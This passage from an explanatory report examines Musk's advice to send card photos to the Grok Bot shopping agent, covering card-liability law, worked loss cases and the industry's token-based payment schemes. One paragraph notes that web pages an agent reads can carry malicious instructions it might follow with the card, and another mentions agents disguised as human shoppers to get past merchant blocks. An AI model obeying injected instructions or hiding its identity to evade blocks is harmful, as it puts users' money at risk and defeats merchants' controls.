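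Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, and he named the company and the events it would cover. His August post fits the precedent better, because "Try it out" asks people to act in return for the promise. Even without a contract, a court can compensate people who lost money by reasonably relying on a promise.

The consumer terms exclude statements by the company's employees and representatives. But the October promise named SpaceX as the payer, and SpaceX isn't the company in the contract. The 12 October version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) names SpaceXAI LLC, and the 27 October version names SpaceX Super Intelligence LLC, at the same address. A user could argue that SpaceX made a separate promise that the exclusion doesn't cover. SpaceX would probably reply that Musk was speaking for the whole group.

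SpaceX could also argue that a one-line comment on X is too vague to be an offer. Courts ask how a reasonable reader would understand the words. In 1999, a federal court in New York rejected a claim for a Harrier jump jet that a Pepsi commercial had jokingly offered for seven million points. Musk doesn't seem to have been joking, but his comment was less specific than the commercial, which named a price. Texas courts are also sceptical of people who say they relied on a statement that their written contract contradicts.

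The user who booked the flight has one of the weakest claims. He sent the photo and received his ticket before Musk promised anything, so he can't have relied on the promise for that booking. A stranger who read the exchange and sent a card photo the next day would have a stronger claim.

Texas law also lets consumers sue over deceptive business practices, and companies can't easily make them waive that right, so the choice of Texas law doesn't help SpaceXAI in every respect. But few people will sue over one plane ticket. Avoiding embarrassing headlines is probably a stronger reason for SpaceX to pay, which favours claimants with a large following on X.

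### What American card law covers

The Truth in Lending Act limits a credit card holder's liability for unauthorised charges to $50. If a thief has only the card number, the holder normally owes nothing. Visa and Mastercard also promise cardholders zero liability for most unauthorised charges.

Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act and Regulation E, the limit on a debit card holder's liability depends on how quickly they report the problem.

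| What the thief has | When the holder tells the bank | Most the holder can lose |
|---|---|---|
| The card | Within two business days of discovering the loss | $50 |
| The card | Later, but within 60 days after the bank sends the statement showing the theft | $500 |
| Only the number | Within the same 60 days | $0 |
| Either | After the 60 days | Also whatever the thief takes after the 60 days and before the report |

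A thief with a card photo has only the number, so the holder has 60 days to report the first fraudulent charges without losing anything. Waiting is still a bad idea because the money has already left the bank account.

#### When the user handed over the card willingly

Under the credit card rules, a charge is unauthorised only if the person making it has no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder gets no benefit from it. Regulation E, which covers debit cards, is stricter. If a man lends his debit card to his cousin for $50 of groceries and the cousin spends $300, the man is liable for the full $300 unless he has told the bank that the cousin may no longer use the card.

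Regulators wrote these rules about people, and it's unsettled how they apply to software. A bank could treat Grok Bot like the cousin, or as a tool the user used to make the purchase himself. Either way, the purchase will probably count as authorised even if the agent misinterpreted its instructions.

If a thief later gets the card number, the thief's purchases are unauthorised, even though the cardholder allowed Grok Bot to buy a ticket. Under Regulation E, carelessness such as writing a PIN on a debit card doesn't increase the holder's liability, so sending a card photo to an AI agent shouldn't either.

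#### Chargebacks

Banks can also recover money through a chargeback under the card networks' rules. Besides theft, customers can usually dispute a credit or debit card purchase that never arrived or didn't match its description, often for up to 120 days. The shop can contest the claim with evidence, and it usually wins if it supplied what the customer ordered.

### Three cases

The following cases involve an American traveller who has sent Grok Bot a photo of her card. The amounts are invented.

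#### A $640 ticket for the wrong date

On 20 October she asks for a flight on Friday 13 November. The agent buys a nonrefundable $640 ticket for Saturday the 14th directly from the airline. The Friday flight would have cost the same.

Her best remedy is the airline's cancellation policy. US rules require airlines to let customers who book at least seven days before departure either hold a fare for 24 hours without paying or cancel within 24 hours for a full refund. Most airlines offer the refund. If she notices the mistake that evening, she gets back all $640.

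The rule doesn't bind online travel agencies, though, and an agent looking for the best price may well buy from one. The confirmation may also go to the agent's inbox, as it did with Musk's LEGO order, so she could miss the deadline without seeing the date.

Suppose she notices the mistake a week later, when the Friday flight costs $710. If her fare allows free changes, she pays the $70 difference. If it doesn't allow changes, she has to buy a new ticket and ends up $710 worse off than if the agent had booked the right day.

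A chargeback would probably fail, since the airline sold the ticket that the agent ordered. The statutory limits on liability don't help either, because the cardholder authorised the agent to buy a flight. She shouldn't tell the bank that a thief did it, because that would be false and the airline could produce a booking in her name.

That leaves Musk's promise, which fits this case better than the others. She would need $710 to recover her full loss. If SpaceX refunds only the $640 price of the wrong ticket, she is still $70 short. Under the consumer terms, she would get nothing unless she could show gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

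#### A fake airline site

This time the agent pays $380 for a ticket on a fake copy of an airline's website. The traveller discovers at check-in that she has no booking and buys a seat on the same flight for $900.

The real airline owes her nothing, because it never received the $380. She has a much better chance of recovering the money through her bank, because a ticket that never existed is a strong case for a chargeback. For credit cards, the law also treats a failure to deliver as a billing error. She must write to the bank within 60 days after it sends the first statement showing the charge. She can withhold the disputed $380 while the bank investigates, which it must finish within two billing cycles and at most 90 days.

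With a debit card, the $380 is missing from her account while the bank investigates. The bank normally has ten business days, and if it needs longer it must generally return the money provisionally. She may also have to argue that the payment was unauthorised. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who made it got the card details by fraud, but the bank could reply that her own agent submitted the payment. A chargeback for a ticket that never arrived avoids this argument.

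After the refund, she has still paid $900 for a flight she expected to cost $380. The bank won't cover the extra $520. Musk's promise might, because typing a card number into a criminal's website looks like both a purchasing mistake and a leak. SpaceX could argue that the criminal caused the loss.

If she had paid through Link, the thief couldn't have charged her again, and she could presumably still dispute the $380 with the bank behind her real card. Her fingerprint approval would make it harder to call the payment unauthorised, but it wouldn't show that anyone delivered a ticket. But the fake site has her real card number, so she should ask the bank for a new one today.

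#### A copied card used elsewhere

The agent books the right flight, but somebody gets hold of the card photo and spends $2,300 at an electronics shop in January.

This is an ordinary unauthorised charge, so airline rules are irrelevant. On a credit card she should owe nothing, and at worst $50. On a debit card she owes nothing if she reports the charge in time. If the bank sends her statement on 31 January 2027, she has until 1 April. If she misses that date, the thief takes another $400 on 10 April, and she calls the bank two days later, she could lose the $400 but not the original $2,300.

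The bank may reverse the payment through a chargeback, and the shop then usually bears the loss. If the payment passed the extra 3D Secure check, the bank that issued the card usually bears the loss instead.

The part of Musk's promise about leaks would therefore cost SpaceX little, because banks and shops already absorb most of the direct losses and few users could prove a leak. The promise could still matter for the remaining losses, such as a late fee when a bill payment bounces because a thief has emptied the user's account.

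### How Britain and the EU differ

Passengers in Britain and the EU have no general legal right to cancel a plane ticket within 24 hours of booking, so a ticket booked for the wrong date would be harder to fix there unless the airline voluntarily allows such cancellations or US rules cover the flight.

EU law makes banks refund unauthorised payments, usually by the end of the next business day, but lets them make the customer bear up to €50 of the loss. A customer who was grossly negligent can lose the whole amount, and a bank could well argue that sending a card photo to an AI agent was grossly negligent. That argument fails if the bank didn't require the extra identity check for the payment, unless the customer acted fraudulently.

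The British limit is £35, and customers generally owe nothing when a thief uses their card details in an online shop. A British credit card company also shares the seller's liability for a breach of contract if the item cost more than £100 and no more than £30,000. This can help if an airline fails to honour a ticket, but not if the agent booked the wrong day.

SpaceXSI's contract is also milder for European consumers. Their disputes go to Irish courts under Irish law, and they keep the mandatory protections of their home country. The company accepts responsibility for losses that were reasonably foreseeable when the customer signed up, and it would have some trouble arguing that fraud with a leaked card was unforeseeable.

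## How security commentators and the payment industry responded

Musk's advice to photograph a card drew far more jokes than analysis. Many journalists and X users thought it sounded reckless, but few, if any, named security researchers or payment professionals appear to have addressed the card photo itself, though some may well have done so in posts that reporters didn't pick up. Visa and Mastercard have shown their views mostly by building systems that let an agent pay without holding the card number.

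### Who said what

The most senior critic in the AI industry was Thibault Sottiaux, an executive at OpenAI. According to 快科技, he replied to Musk that in that case he might as well leave his card right there. He attached a picture of a mock card with his own name and the invented brand "NOVA". Sottiaux knows AI agents well, but his employer sells competing ones. He didn't explain what he thought would go wrong, or whether OpenAI's own agents would be any safer with a card photo.

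After Musk posted the LEGO screenshot, International Cyber Digest, an X account that covers cybersecurity, accused him of "broadcasting my home address and order details to 242 million followers", according to ynet. Enderman, the YouTuber who tried to cancel the order, responded to the screenshot by advising people not to share personal information online. Much of the coverage combined this story with the one about card photos, so readers could easily mistake these remarks for judgments on card photos, even though a picture sent in a private chat has a much smaller audience than a post by Musk.

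The security companies Profero, NewCore and Claroc studied Grok products in the same months, but they weren't responding to Musk's advice and didn't test card photos. Their findings are still more useful than any quip on X. In an article on all three, ynet asks whether developing products too fast is hurting SpaceXAI.

Technology journalists were nearly all hostile. RedUSERS wrote that most people would have stopped at the photo and realised that such ease is itself dangerous. IBTimes UK reported privacy warnings and complaints about unclear safeguards alongside the jokes. Marquis headed her article "Please don't let the AI shop for you." Landymore was just as scornful but conceded that the LEGO order showed the agent could use a card. These writers have no particular expertise in payments, and stories that embarrass Musk attract readers.

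The Hungarian technology site PCWPlus, in *Elon Musk be akarta mutatni, milyen menő a Grok*, says Musk photographed both sides of his card for the LEGO order and doubts that he had thought it through. He probably didn't photograph the back. Nothing in his screenshot suggests that he did, and his American Express card has its security code on the front, so he had little reason to.

The two known supporters were Musk and the user who booked the flight. The user praised the method's convenience and Musk offered compensation, but neither argued that the method was secure.

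A more thoughtful comment came on 28 September, twelve days before Musk's advice, when the Mac developer Michael Tsai (2026) wrote in a blog post titled *Grok Bot* that he didn't trust xAI or Meta with his data, but guessed that most people would "throw caution to the wind in order to get results". He also quoted Dare Obasanjo, another technology commentator, who had heard good things about Grok Bot from people he takes seriously but refused to use it on principle. Neither was discussing card photos, but Tsai's guess fits what happened next rather well.

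### Is a chat worse than a checkout form?

One defense of sending a card photo is that people already share their card details widely. They type card numbers into dozens of websites, including those of unfamiliar shops, and have handed cards to waiters and hotel clerks for decades. Thieves also steal card numbers from ordinary shops, including about 40 million from the tills of the US retailer Target in 2013. Banks refund most card fraud, so the cardholder usually loses an hour on the phone and has to wait for a new card.

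Much of this is right. Card numbers were never very secret, and Sottiaux's comparison with posting the card in public is an exaggeration. The point about refunds also holds for theft, although somebody still bears the loss, but it doesn't help with a ticket booked for the wrong day.

The defence is weaker on what happens to the card number afterwards. A checkout form usually passes it to a payment processor that works under the card industry's storage rules, while a chat keeps the photo. ynet and The Yeshiva World note that xAI's privacy policy allows the company to retain images that users upload and to train models on users' content. Conversations that users delete should be removed within 30 days, with some exceptions. ynet adds that xAI warns users against giving Grok sensitive personal information.

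That policy may not be the one that applies, though it was an obvious place for a reporter to look. Grok Bot's own privacy page refers users to Cursor's policy, so a user who deletes a card photo shouldn't count on the 30 days. Criticising SpaceXAI for leaving users unsure which policy protects the photo would be fairer than claiming that the company will certainly train on it.

Shops also keep card numbers for one-click purchases, but unlike a chat, a shop can replace the number with a payment token.

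The agent also reads other people's web pages between receiving the card and using it, and those pages can contain malicious instructions that it might follow. Entering the card in a checkout form doesn't carry this risk. This is the best objection to sending a card photo, and hardly anyone raised it in October. Better models have made such attacks much less likely to succeed, but the good results come from tests of other companies' products.

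RedUSERS's complaint about ease is less convincing, because shoppers have coped with one-click buying since Amazon introduced it in the 1990s. But one click charges a saved card at one shop for an item the customer has just looked at, whereas an agent with a card photo can choose both the shop and the item. A pause for approval before payment would give the user back some control over those choices. Meta's agent Muse asks its user to confirm each operation by default, though the user can give it standing permission instead, as RedUSERS also notes. Grok Bot's users can set up a similar pause and remove it just as easily.

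Typing the number into Vault would not, however, address Tsai's distrust of the company. A user who shares that distrust could reasonably let the agent find a flight and then pay for it themselves.

### How the payment industry wants agents to pay

The payment industry was developing an alternative to card photos long before anyone took one for Grok Bot. On 6 October, four days before Musk's advice, PYMNTS's *AI Agents Bring Shoppers, but Merchants Must Close the Sale* (2026) reported that Visa's Pavan HS had listed identity, payment credentials, fraud controls and service after the purchase as questions that agents raise for shops. His remarks were general, as are the other statements from the card networks below.

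PYMNTS's *Visa and Mastercard Put Tokens in Charge of AI Commerce* (June 2026) argues that control of the transaction matters more than control of the interface. People may shop through ChatGPT, Muse or Grok Bot, but whoever issues the payment token sets the limits on what the agent can spend. Visa and Mastercard have an obvious interest in this arrangement because they earn fees when people pay by card, but that doesn't make the engineering any worse.

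#### Visa

Visa launched its programme, Visa Intelligent Commerce, in April 2025. Suppose the Denver traveller uses an agent that belongs to it:

1. She adds her card to the agent's service, and her bank checks that she is the cardholder.
2. Visa gives the service a payment token in place of the card number.
3. She approves an instruction, such as a flight to Boston for up to $250, with a passkey.
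4. The agent finds a ticket and pays with the token.
5. Visa compares the charge with her instruction, and her bank decides whether to approve it.

Shops also need to tell a genuine agent from a thief's program, so Visa published the Trusted Agent Protocol in October 2025. An approved agent signs its requests to a shop's website with a secret digital key, and the shop checks the signature against a public key that Visa lists. The signature covers the address of the site and page, expires within minutes and includes a number that works only once, so a criminal who copies it can't use it at another shop or reuse it later.

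By late October 2026, Visa had nearly 50 AI partners in production and expected to double that in the coming months, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Credentials Reach 5.2 Billion as Network Expands Into Agentic Commerce* (2026). There is no public sign that SpaceXAI is one of them. Visa's cryptocurrency unit also has a separate agent wallet called Visa CLI. The unit's head, Cuy Sheffield, announced a new version on 22 November, according to PYMNTS's *Visa Uses Payment Credentials to Verify AI Agents* (2026).

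#### Mastercard

Mastercard's Agent Pay also dates from April 2025 and works in much the same way. The agent can type its token into an ordinary card form, so a shop may not have to rebuild its checkout.

Mastercard also wants agents to use tokenised versions of the cards consumers have chosen, which would preserve their payment preferences and rewards, according to PYMNTS's *Mastercard Backs Tokenized Card Payments for Agentic Commerce* (2026). A traveller who collects airline miles on one card would then not need to send a photo of it to keep earning them. At the end of October, shops and payment processors were still preparing for such purchases.

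#### Google

Google's AP2 is more a way of recording a user's permission than a means of payment. Google published it in September 2025 with the support of more than 60 companies, including Mastercard, PayPal and American Express. The user gives permission through a mandate, a digital document they sign with a key on their own device.

The original design uses different mandates depending on whether the buyer is present. A traveller who is present signs the finished cart, which contains the exact flight and price. If she wants the agent to buy a ticket overnight when the fare drops, she signs her conditions in advance, such as the route, the date and a maximum price of $200. A further mandate goes to the card network and the bank so that they know an agent took part.

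AP2 leaves the actual payment to other systems. A wallet that supports AP2 can supply a card token, so the shopping agent doesn't need to handle the card number. The first version also relied heavily on lists of trusted companies, which wallets and shops would keep, to identify agents.

#### OpenAI and Stripe

OpenAI and Stripe published their Agentic Commerce Protocol in September 2025, along with Instant Checkout, a feature that let Americans buy from Etsy sellers inside ChatGPT. The shop sends the order details to ChatGPT, and the buyer confirms them there. Stripe then issues a token that only that shop can charge, up to a set amount and for a limited time. The shop still decides whether to accept the order, and it handles delivery and refunds.

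This is probably the tidiest of the four arrangements, because the agent doesn't have to navigate a website made for people. It has also had the most public setback. In March 2026, OpenAI said that the first version of Instant Checkout hadn't been flexible enough and that it would let shops use their own checkouts while it focused on helping people find products. The protocol still exists, but an agent can use it only with shops that have connected to it.

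### How the schemes compare with a card photo

| | Card photo | Visa and Mastercard tokens | Google's AP2 | OpenAI and Stripe's protocol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent can spend | Whatever the bank allows, at any shop | Amounts within the limits attached to the token | What the signed mandate permits | A set amount at one shop, for a limited time |
| How to withdraw permission | Replace the card | Cancel the token and keep the card | Let the mandate expire, or block the payment method behind it | Cancel the token |
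| Proof of consent | The chat | The cardholder's approval, with a record at the network | A document signed by the user | The buyer's confirmation of the order |
| Where it works | Any online shop that takes the card and lets the agent in | Potentially most of the same shops, though some need changes | Shops and wallets that support it | Shops that have connected to it |

The biggest practical difference between a token and a card photo is in how the traveller withdraws permission. If she loses faith in her agent, she can cancel its token and keep using the card. If she sent a photo instead, she can delete the chat and hope the card details aren't misused, or ask for a new card and update whatever else she pays for with it.

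Proof of consent can help or hurt a traveler in a dispute. Suppose she wanted to fly on Friday, but the agent bought a $640 ticket for Saturday. If she had signed a mandate in advance for a Friday flight, she could use it to show the company that runs the agent that the agent had ignored her instructions. But if she had signed a finished cart that showed Saturday without reading it, the airline would have her signature on the wrong date. If she had sent a card photo instead, the two sides would have to argue over a chat that may say only "book me something next weekend".

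The schemes also protect better against a fake airline site than a photo does, because of the token. A thief who gets a token that works for only one seller has to collect the money as that seller, which normally requires an account with a payment company that checks its customers and can freeze the funds. The signatures don't provide this protection, because Visa's protocol lets a shop check the agent but doesn't help the agent check whether the shop is honest.

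Merchants may not welcome every agent that identifies itself. Amazon has blocked Grok Bot and United has banned booking agents, both for reasons other than being unable to identify them. A reliable signature would help merchants admit the agents they want and block the rest. An agent that types a card number into a form and passes for a human customer can sometimes get in where one that identifies itself can't, which creates an incentive to disguise agents as people.

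### What the schemes don't fix

Payment tokens don't improve an agent's judgement. On 5 November, Visa (2026) published a benchmark in which 22 models from 12 labs worked through 15 shopping tasks, such as choosing a TV or a laptop. Each model had to find out what the customer needed through conversation and buy nothing if no product was suitable. It also had to learn enough to justify its choice, so a lucky guess didn't count. The models failed 42.8% of the runs. The best model passed 82.2% and the worst 28.9%, which is consistent with three attempts at each task.

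Visa's results give some support to Marquis's plea not to let AI shop at all, even though Visa wants it to. They don't carry over directly to flights, because Visa deliberately tested vague requests, while a traveller who gives a route, a date and a price limit has already settled most of what the models had difficulty with. Still, the best model failed more than one run in six, and neither a correctly limited token nor a signed AP2 mandate would stop it from paying for the wrong laptop.

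The systems are also barely in use. In September, Visa's chief executive, Ryan McInerney, said, "We are seeing adoption for shopping", but he couldn't say the same of payments, according to PYMNTS's *Visa CEO Says AI Shopping Has Arrived but Agentic Payments Haven’t* (2026). Seven weeks later, *Visa targets more agentic commerce amid thin transactions* (Hobart-Williams, 2026) reported that purchases between businesses showed promise but AI-driven commerce as a whole remained low. Because use is low, criminals haven't had much reason to attack these systems yet, so a clean record so far would be weak evidence that they are secure.

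Visa's figures may also miss the practice Musk recommended. When Grok Bot reads a card number from a photo and types it into an airline's form, the payment presumably looks like any other online card payment. Visa could then see few agent purchases even if thousands of people were sending card photos every week. The customer's bank would not be able to tell the difference either.

Sharing purchase instructions with a card network also reduces privacy. In an ordinary purchase, the network learns the shop and the amount. An instruction to buy two tickets to Boston for a particular Friday reveals more, and some people would rather not share their travel plans with Visa to protect a card number they can replace.

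It is also unclear which scheme will win. They overlap, and some can work together. For example, a wallet could attach a Mastercard token to an AP2 mandate. But a small hotel with an old booking system may support none of them, and its owner is unlikely to study the protocols. If the schemes leave out too many shops, the agent's users will fall back on whatever payment method works everywhere.

### Why people will probably keep sending photos

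A card photo works nearly everywhere. Sending one takes a few seconds and requires no wallet, passkey or supported country, and even old hotel booking systems have a field for the card number. Link, the one limited payment method that Grok Bot is known to offer, is closed to new users in most countries. Visa's 50 partners don't help a traveller in Manchester or Madrid if Grok Bot isn't one of them.

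SpaceXAI had already shown that an assistant can shop without a card photo. In June it launched Go with the delivery company Gopuff, as 快科技 also reports. Go runs inside Gopuff's app, fills a basket from a request such as snacks for a match, and lets returning customers check out with one tap. One-tap checkout is easy there because Gopuff runs the shop and holds the customer's account. Musk promised that Grok Bot would search the whole internet for the best deal, but most online sellers have no such arrangement with SpaceXAI.

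Sending a photo doesn't save much time, however, because connecting a wallet is slow only the first time. For users whose country or bank doesn't support Link, a separate card with a low limit, or a virtual card if their bank offers one, would provide much of the same benefit. A card with a $700 limit that only the agent uses is less neat than a signed mandate, but hotels with old booking pages will accept it.
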